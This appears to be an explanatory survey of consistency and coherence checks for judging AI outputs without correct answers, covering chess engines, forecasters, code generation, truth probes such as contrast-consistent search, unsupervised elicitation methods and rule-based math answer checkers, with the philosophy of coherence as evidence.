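Even a real fault can be hard to repair. In ordinary software, a failing test points to a place in the code, but *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that the cause of a language model's contradiction may lie somewhere in billions of trained parameters.

### Chess engines

Chess, unlike ordinary language, allows exact rules. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers used four rules:

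- **Board transformations:** rotating or reflecting the board should not change the score if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.
- **Recommended moves:** playing the move that Leela considers best should leave the score about the same.
- **Forced moves:** playing the only legal move should not change the score.
- **Position mirroring:** giving each side the other's pieces, and the move, should not change the score for the player to move.

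They generated 200,000 random positions for the first rule and took 400,000 from a database of master-level games for the others. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
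| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large contradictions were rare. Rotating or reflecting the board changed the score by more than 0.75 in about 40 of the 200,000 positions. The two boards have the same true value, so at least one score in each of these pairs was off by more than 0.375. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate. A chess player can see that the first estimate was wrong, but the consistency test alone shows only that the two estimates contradict each other.

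More computation reduced the contradictions but did not eliminate them. Leela evaluates a position by exploring possible continuations, and the main test allowed 400 search steps. With eight times as many steps (3,200), the share of recommended moves that changed the score by more than 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the share that changed it by more than 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%.

Fluri and colleagues also searched for contradictions with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random positions, keeps those with the largest contradictions, and alters and recombines them over many generations. With 1,600 search steps and 50,000 positions per method, 0.09% of the algorithm's positions had gaps above 0.75, compared with 0.01% of random ones. In two repeat runs, the algorithm's figures were 0.2% and 0.08%. Small gaps were more common in random sampling, where 15.0% of positions had gaps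 above 0.05, compared with 8.9% for the algorithm. A low violation rate on random inputs is therefore a poor guide to how many serious errors a directed search could find.

A violation rate also doesn't measure how well an engine plays. The researchers adjusted two versions of Stockfish, another engine, until each played about as well as Leela. One used a neural network to evaluate positions, while the other used handwritten rules and searched about 50 times as many positions. Mirroring changed the score by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions for the neural network version and 1.4% for the handwritten version. When the handwritten version searched only as much as the neural network version, it played worse and was no longer more consistent.

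### Forecasts of future events

Forecasts suit this method because nobody can check them until the events happen. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events years ahead, scored each contradiction from 0 to 1, and called those above 0.2 strong. For an event and its opposite, whose probabilities should total 100%, a strong contradiction is a total above 120% or below 80%.

GPT-4 strongly violated this negation rule in 10.9% of cases, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did much worse on a rule from probability theory, which it strongly violated in 58.8% of cases. The rule is that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(B) × P(A given B), because both are the probability that A and B both happen.

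Later studies have tested newer models and asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview against ten consistency rules. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better. On questions from forecasting websites, forecasters' overall inconsistency correlated with their Brier scores at 0.62 or 0.85, depending on how the researchers measured inconsistency. On questions written from news articles, the correlation was 0.49 or 0.66.

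The correlation varied much more between individual rules. It was strongest, at up to 0.92 with the Brier score, for violations of the rule that the chance of P times the chance of Q given P must equal the chance of both. For the negation rule, it ranged from 0.67 on the website questions to −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and caution that some of the overall correlation arises because better models do better at everything. But general ability doesn't explain all of it, since error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated less strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

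#### Measuring contradictions with bets

A test that uses one rule at a time can miss contradictions that appear only when many forecasts are combined. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti to look for any contradiction in a set of forecasts. Suppose a bettor can buy or sell bets at the probabilities a model gives. By the theorem, those probabilities are *coherent*, meaning that they fit a single probability distribution, exactly when no combination of bets guarantees a profit. A combination that does guarantee one is called a *Dutch book*.

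In one example, a model put the chance that a stock's return would fall in a certain range at 40.00%, and in the next range at 38.33%. When asked about the two ranges together, it answered 81.67%, although the separate probabilities add up to 78.33%. At these probabilities, a bettor who buys a third of a unit on each separate range and sells a third of a unit on the combined range makes about 0.011 units whatever the stock does, which is a third of the gap of 3.34 percentage points.

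Andrews and Sarkar define incoherence as the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. They prove that this profit equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of a change is the largest adjustment to any single forecast. The true probabilities are coherent, so at least one forecast must be off by at least this amount. In the example, at least one of the three is wrong by 1.1 percentage points or more. The calculation gives this lower bound on the largest error for any set of forecasts whose logical relations the tester knows.

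They tested 15 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 14 questions about the next day's return for each of 100 stock-date pairs. Each question went to a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This means the largest error in each set of 14 forecasts from Mistral's model averaged at least about 20 percentage points.

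The models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy were very similar (rank correlation 0.91), although their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 showed a statistically clear difference in coherence, but only 32 did in Brier score.

The result of a consistency test depends on how the tester asks the questions. In experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, adding an irrelevant note such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made the forecasts significantly less coherent. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, incoherence almost disappeared. A model that sees all the questions at once can make its answers consistent, so a test that asks the questions together may miss contradictions between answers given to different users.

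#### Whether consistency improves accuracy

Consistency doesn't help rank forecasters when all of them are consistent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study based on questions from a prediction market, scored models on whether the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to 100%. Every model scored between 0.993 and 0.996. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest consistency score but the least accurate forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.303, while o3 was near the bottom for consistency but among the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.188.

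Making a forecaster more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks a model related questions and adjusts contradictory forecasts until they agree. For example, if the model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the system changes these to about 45% and 55%. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules the system used, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

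The arithmetic helps explain why accuracy barely changed. Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by how much correcting it is guaranteed to raise the *logarithmic score*, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. In the example, the correction raises the total score of the two forecasts by about 0.01 whether or not the event happens. But the guarantee covers only the total. If the event happens, lowering its forecast from 50% to 45% makes that forecast worse.

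Training for accuracy does not remove every contradiction. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outcomes of tens of thousands of past events. Training reduced the model's consistency violations by 15% overall and by 75% for the rule on two events both happening, but violations of the negation rule, one of the simplest, rose by 46%.

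Models' confidence in their answers can also be inconsistent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. A model is well *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. Common methods for improving calibration left these contradictions unchanged.

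### Asking the same question again

A simpler kind of test puts the same question to a generator several times. In terms of P and Q, the questions are identical, so if there is only one right answer, the answers should be identical too. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) distinguishes this agreement among samples from coherence across related claims. Three well-known methods rely on agreement among samples:

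- *Self-consistency* voting samples several worked solutions and returns the most common final answer.
- SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, samples further responses to the same prompt and checks whether they support each statement in the original response.
- *Semantic entropy* groups sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

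If pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Semantic entropy is zero when all samples mean the same thing and rises as their meanings spread out. Suppose a generator computes 23 × 47 ten times and answers 1801 six times, 1081 three times and 1082 once. The entropy is then about 0.90 nats. Since at most one of these answers can be right, the disagreement proves that at least four of the ten samples are wrong. The correct product is 1081, so seven are actually wrong, and a majority vote returns the wrong answer, 1801.

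If the generator answers 1801 all ten times, the entropy is zero and there is no contradiction to find. Agreement methods detect answers that vary, so they miss an error that the generator repeats. If a generator gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, ten independent samples will all repeat it only 0.6% of the time, so the test will almost always find some disagreement. If it gives that answer 99% of the time, all ten samples will repeat it 90% of the time. Taking a majority vote over more samples doesn't correct the error, because the vote settles on the generator's most common answer, whether right or wrong. Panels of judges that share their mistakes have the same problem.

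Disagreement can also be a false alarm. If a question has several correct answers, a generator may give a different one each time. Even when there is only one correct answer, a method can mistake two wordings of it for different answers.

Related questions can expose errors that repetition misses. In Andrews and Sarkar's main experiment, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, so asking again would have revealed almost nothing. The contradictions appeared only between answers to different questions. Fluri and colleagues repeated identical forecasting questions and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong contradictions between paraphrases.

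The share of samples that agree is also not a good estimate of the chance that a forecast will come true. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compared asking a model for a probability with asking it ten times for a yes or no and using the share of yes answers. The votes gave worse forecasts for all five models tested. GPT-5's Brier score rose from 0.165 to 0.239, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

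### Programs that disagree

Two answers are easier to compare when they are programs, because a tester can run both on the same input and check whether the outputs differ. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove a minimum error rate without knowing the right output. The proof assumes that each task has one correct function, which returns one right output for every input.

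For a given generator and task, the *error* E is the chance that a randomly sampled program returns the wrong output on a randomly chosen input. The *incoherence* I is the chance that two independently sampled programs return different outputs on a randomly chosen input. Unlike error, incoherence can be measured from the programs alone, without knowing the correct outputs.

If two programs return different outputs, at least one of them is wrong. The chance that they differ is therefore no greater than the chance that the first is wrong or the second is wrong. Each is wrong with probability E, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most E + E. This gives

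I ≤ 2E, and therefore E ≥ I/2

If pairs of programs disagree on 18% of inputs, the average error rate is at least 9%, but it may be far higher. Suppose that on every input 10% of programs are wrong and all the wrong ones return the same output. Two random programs then disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. The disagreement rate is also 18% if 90% of programs are wrong and return the same wrong output, so it cannot distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 90%.

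Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models from mid-2025 or earlier on 426 Python tasks from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. For each task, they sampled ten programs and generated 1,000 inputs by altering the benchmark's test inputs. On each input, they compared the outputs of two randomly chosen programs. They used the benchmarks' reference solutions only to measure the true error.

| Average over 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
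|---|---|---|
| Error | 30.1% | 10.5% |
| Incoherence | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| Minimum error that the incoherence proves | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Erroneous tasks with some disagreement | 69% | 66% |
| Error on tasks with no disagreement | 18.7% | 4.7% |

The test found a disagreement in 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which a model made errors. It gave no false alarms, because the inequality implies that incoherence is zero whenever error is zero. This guarantee assumes that each input has only one correct output. If a task description leaves open how to handle an empty list, two programs can handle it differently and both be acceptable. Even when this assumption holds, a disagreement shows only that at least one of the programs is wrong, and the user still has to find out which.

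The missed third consists mainly of errors that the programs share. On MBPP tasks with no observed disagreement, the average error rate was 18.7%. This average includes tasks with no errors, so the rate on the missed tasks must be higher. If the ten programs for a task disagreed in more than about 0.3% of comparisons, 1,000 comparisons would reveal a disagreement at least 95% of the time. Programs can be wrong this often and disagree this rarely only if nearly all of them return the same wrong output on the same inputs, as happens when a model misreads a task in the same way every time. In other cases, the random comparisons may have missed rare disagreements, but these would add little to the average error.

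Sampling more programs makes it more likely that one will differ. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task detected 40% of the erroneous tasks. Ten programs detected 72% and fifty detected 81%, but the cost rose from about $9 to $44. Using 10,000 test inputs instead of 100 helped less, raising detection from 68% to 74%.

Raising GPT-4o's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, from 0.2 to 1 also increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%. Part of the gain may come from extra errors that the randomness introduces, which are easy to detect because they differ from program to program.

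Incoherence was more useful for comparing models than for judging a model's work on a single task. Ranking the 16 models by the number of tasks with disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the number with errors, with rank correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. The correlation between incoherence and error across a single model's tasks averaged only 0.56 and 0.69, respectively.

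## Why a consistent set of answers can be false

Suppose a generator judges three statements: "it rained in Lima yesterday", "Ann owns a bicycle" and "the museum closes on Mondays". The statements are logically independent, meaning that every combination of true and false is consistent. Only one of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations matches the facts. With twenty independent statements, only one of the 1,048,576 consistent combinations does.

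A consistency test can reject a set of answers only when the statements are related. Suppose the generator judges three statements and their negations, giving six verdicts that can combine in 64 ways. Requiring opposite verdicts for a statement and its negation rules out 56 of them. If the generator guesses at random, passing this test raises the chance that every verdict is right from 1 in 64 to 1 in 8. The other seven combinations that pass contain wrong verdicts, and in one of them all six are wrong.

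Even a mathematical theory can be consistent and prove something false. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. We can add an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, or more exactly that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the original axioms. If the enlarged theory contained a contradiction, Peano arithmetic could refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, but its new axiom is false.

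Questions about particular numbers would not expose the error. For each number, the enlarged theory correctly proves that the number does not encode such a proof. It also proves that some number does, but no contradiction follows from any finite list of its theorems.

### Coherence as evidence

Philosophers have long debated whether coherence, a stronger property than consistency, could be evidence of truth. A set is usually called coherent if its members support one another, so that assuming some of them makes the others more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two standard objections. One is that coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to each other, so it is unclear why it should reveal anything about the world. The other is that two systems of beliefs could be equally coherent and contradict each other. Olsson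 (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, adds that a well-written novel may be more coherent than reality.

The philosopher C. I. Lewis defended coherence in 1946 by arguing that unreliable witnesses can establish a fact if they independently tell the same story. So many false stories are possible that two mistaken witnesses would rarely tell the same one.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely answers to a question, and each of two witnesses names the right one 10% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. They are both right 1% of the time and agree on a wrong answer only about 0.08% of the time. So when they agree, they are right about 92% of the time, compared with 10% for either witness alone.

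Lewis thought this works only if each report has some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, writing that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required" as long as the witnesses are independent.

Bayes' rule can settle the dispute for reports of the same statement. If the reports are independent given whether the statement is true, each multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, just as a verifier's verdict does. A report that doesn't change the statement's probability on its own has a ratio of 1, so even a thousand such reports in agreement leave the odds unchanged. If each report has a ratio of 1.5, however, ten that agree multiply the odds by about 58. Agreement therefore makes a statement more probable only if the reports already have some credibility individually.

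Olsson proves the same result for reports of two different statements that support each other, such as "Robert has a gun" and "Robert is a professional criminal". Not everyone accepts that this refutes BonJour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Huemer, who first published the argument for identical reports, later rejected both of its assumptions. He proposed other definitions of independence and of lacking credibility, under which agreement can raise the probability of a statement but doesn't have to.

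The witnesses' independence matters as much as their credibility. In the example with 1,000 answers, suppose that both witnesses repeat the same false rumour 5% of the time. When they agree, they are then right only about 16% of the time, because most of their agreements come from the rumour. Language models trained on similar text can also share mistakes, as the panels of judges described earlier did.

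### Whether more coherence means more truth

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely to be true. In their example, a detective has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, which explains the alibi. The detective's beliefs now fit together better, but they include one more that could be false. Adding a belief to a set can never raise the probability that every belief in the set is true.

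Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this comparison leaves out the evidence. The detective believes in the twin because of what the investigation found, so we should include that finding when we calculate the probability of the longer story. They gave an example in which a longer, more coherent set is also more probable once all the reports are included.

Turning coherence into a score that reliably indicates truth is still difficult. One measure that Olsson considers divides the probability that all the reported statements are true by the probability that at least one is. If two witnesses both report that a die landed on one, the measure is 1, its highest value. If 99 witnesses report a one and another reports "a one or a two", the measure is only 1/2, because a one is half as likely as a one or a two. But the hundred reports are much better evidence that the die landed on one than the two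 reports are.

Later results apply to every measure that depends only on what the reports state. In 2003, Bovens and Stephan Hartmann described two sets of three statements, one of which is more likely to be true when the witnesses' reliability is low and the other when it is high. A measure based on content alone has to rank the sets the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. This holds even if the witnesses are independent, individually credible and equally reliable. Olsson proved a similar theorem in a different way in 2005.

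These theorems show that no such measure is always right, but one could still be usually right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases, for almost all the established measures.

### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have tested whether consistency can be used to identify truth inside a language model. A model represents text as *activations*, long lists of numbers, and a *probe* is a small function that estimates some property of the text from them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained probes to recognise true statements without labelled examples. They argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a model are likely to share.

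Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". The researchers subtract the average activation of each kind, so that the probe does not simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

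L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless at least one probability is near zero. For instance, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true", so the researchers reported whichever reading was more accurate.

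Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when the researchers put wrongly answered questions in the prompt. For the model UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

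#### The theorems

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It could record whether the answer is yes, whether the question has an even number of letters, or the result of a coin toss. Theorem 1 considers the probe with

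p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

and states that it achieves the lowest possible loss. The proof substitutes these values into the two terms:

- The first term is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0.
- The second is min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0.

The loss is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. The probe's final prediction is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h(q). For three questions there are eight possible functions h, and all eight have zero loss. These are the same eight combinations as in the three-statement example.

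Real probes produce probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so they can only approach zero loss. Theorem 2 covers them, using a slightly corrected loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. One can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on any chosen questions. This reverses the probe's answers to those questions but leaves the loss exactly the same. One can therefore make any probe give any desired set of answers.

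Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems do not predict which probe CCS will learn. The theorems prove that arbitrary probes with the best loss exist, but a simple probe might be unable to express them, or training might never reach them. CCS could still find truth if truth were the most prominent feature in the activations. Its success would then depend on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, because the loss does not favor truth.

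#### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice using film reviews, which the probe had to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. They then trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points on activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They also tested two standard methods for unlabelled data: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters.

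Without the added words "Banana" and "Shed", PCA, k-means and CCS all classified the reviews accurately. With them, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means separated the reviews by added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

A second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned version of another model, T5, the prompt had to repeat the opinion several times to produce a clear effect. The researchers note that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, and so may not have represented her beliefs at all.

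In a third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. Earlier examples in the prompt described Alice as opposing capitalism and giving the wrong answer whenever a text is about a company. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer. They did well on other topics, so a test that left out companies would have missed the problem. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer.

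Consistency may explain little of CCS's original success. PCA does not use the consistency rule, but when Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between paired activations, its accuracy was 70.1%, close to CCS's 71.2%. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also gave the same answers more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

Adding more consistency rules might exclude features such as "Banana" and "Shed", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because representing the beliefs of many people and groups helps a model predict internet text. A person's beliefs can obey the same rules as the truth. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few features that obey these rules, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many.

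Even a probe trained on labels can have this problem if the labels fit two features equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies probes that cannot distinguish the truth from the answer a model's instructions prescribe. Further tests on the same kind of data did not reveal the ambiguity, which shows up only when the two answers differ.

### Internal coherence maximization

A later method adds a stronger requirement than negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. A pretrained model has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. If D is a set of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, its score is

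U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum measures *mutual predictability*, which is high when the model can confidently infer each label from the rest. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same mathematics problem both labelled "true". α sets the balance between the two parts. Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It repairs any contradictions and keeps a change if the score rises. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it escape poor starting points.

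The researchers then trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of CCS probes and of the same models trained on reference labels.

| Task | ICM labels | CCS probe | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging answers that may repeat common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
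| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | not reported | 80.5% |

The reference labels for Alpaca were single human judgements, which can be wrong. On the blog posts, people were right only 60% of the time, so ICM drew out an ability that human labellers could not have taught. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

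Consistency rules played a limited part in this success. Removing them made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. But they were essential on Alpaca, because without them the search almost always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. The researchers attribute most of the method's success to mutual predictability, which depends on what the pretrained model has already learned.

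ICM did no better than random guessing on a task built around an imagined person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model saw pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and had to say which was better without labels or any hint of the preference. A set of labels can fit together perfectly under the model's own idea of a good poem, and the score would not reveal that the person has a different idea.

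#### Where the information comes from

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all of them together. To compute it, the model predicts the first answer, then the second given the first, and so on. The most coherent set is therefore the one to which the pretrained model gives the highest probability.

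Their main theorem concerns learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It gives a worst-case lower bound on accuracy, which is best when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the correct answers. So the information about truth comes from pretraining, much as Lewis thought the credibility of agreeing reports has to come from the reports themselves.

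Pretraining will not always supply that information. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one generated by a program. The study divided the probability a model gave to the correct solution by the total probability it gave to that solution and all the wrong ones the program could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

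When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters chose the correct solution 59.0% of the time. When all the errors on a type of problem followed a single false rule, it did so 48.8% of the time, or 49.3% among solutions of equal length, so it showed no preference for correct solutions. Smaller models showed no preference in either case.

One other false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, left the correct solution ahead, at 55.6%, and Krestnikov cannot explain the difference. These models are also far smaller than commercial ones. Still, the main result suggests that a systematic misconception, repeated as often as the truth, can survive training that would filter out scattered mistakes. A search for coherent labels would then have no basis for choosing the truth over the misconception.

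### Stress tests

Test datasets usually lack features that a method could mistake for truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built harder datasets and used them to test CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models. Instead of ICM, they used a method that takes less compute and that earlier work had found to be about as accurate. It repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. They also tested probes trained to decide which of two numbers is larger, an easy task with known answers.

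The first challenge was a prominent feature unrelated to truth. When the prompt stated that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. On political statements, the researchers asked for factual correctness, but nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched factual correctness. The only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA probes.

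The second challenge was training data with few or no examples of one kind. Someone looking for malicious computer commands, for instance, will probably have mostly harmless ones to learn from. The researchers measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them exceeded 0.75. The probe trained instead on comparing numbers reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

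On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well as usual, or better, when every one was wrong. The researchers had expected both extremes of imbalance to hurt performance.

The third challenge was questions without a definite answer. The researchers mixed mathematical solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics, so nearly all the variation in scores would come from the mathematics. For every method without access to the correct labels, the mathematics contributed less than 60% of the variation, where 50% would mean that the two contributed equally. Some of these methods separated right solutions from wrong ones well, but their confidence did not show which questions had a definite answer.

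Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined many probes, and the other trained a probe on unlabelled hard examples together with labelled easy ones. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people use these methods when they have no correct labels to check the results against.

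## Answer keys, rule-based filters and test suites

If a correct answer is available, a checker can compare the output with it instead of looking for contradictions. Most mathematics benchmarks work this way. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes the usual checker as a program that extracts the final answer from a response, normalises it and compares it with the answer key.

Suppose the question is "What is the probability of getting exactly one head in two tosses of a fair coin?" The answer key has "1/2", and a model's response ends with "The probability is 0.5."

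The program first has to find the answer. Developers often tell the model to put it in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX that the program can search for. Without a box, the program might look for a set phrase or take the last number. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 percentage points. The program then normalises the answer by removing differences that don't affect the meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs and the full stop after "0.5".

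A program can compare an answer with the key in three ways. A string comparison treats "0.5" and "1/2" as a mismatch because their characters differ. A numerical comparison converts both to 0.5 and accepts any difference below a set tolerance. A symbolic comparison uses computer algebra to test whether one expression minus the other simplifies to zero, which also works for formulas such as (a + 5)(b + 2) and ab + 2a + 5b + 10. Some checkers try all three in turn.

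Sometimes only the question shows that two answers are equivalent. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for an angle. The key was π/4, and a rule-based checker rejected the model's answer of 45°, which is the same angle.

An answer checker also does not test the reasoning behind the final answer. Asked for the chance of exactly one head in two coin tosses, a model might argue that there either is exactly one head or there isn't, so the chance must be 1/2. The answer is right, but the same argument gives 1/2 for three tosses, where the true chance is 3/8. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to GSM8K problems, all with final answers that matched the key. Six relied on faulty reasoning, and three more matched a key that was wrong. None of the faulty solutions came from problems the model solved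 at least 75% of the time.

### How often answer checkers err

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. They used GPT-4o to label whether each answer was equivalent to the key, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. The table gives each checker's recall, or true positive rate.

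| Checker | Average of four mathematics datasets | Lowest of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.99 in mathematics and 0.98 in science, so an answer that passed almost always agreed with the key. A rejection was much weaker evidence that an answer was wrong, since the checkers rejected 42% to 65% of the correct science answers. They also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger generators. The researchers attribute this to difficult questions that only strong models can solve and whose answers are harder for rules to match.

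*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often answers rejected by a rule-based checker are correct. A model wrote four responses to each of about 250,000 mathematics problems, and the checker rejected 226,000 responses that had an answer in the required format. Two language models re-examined these and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and found that the models had misjudged one.

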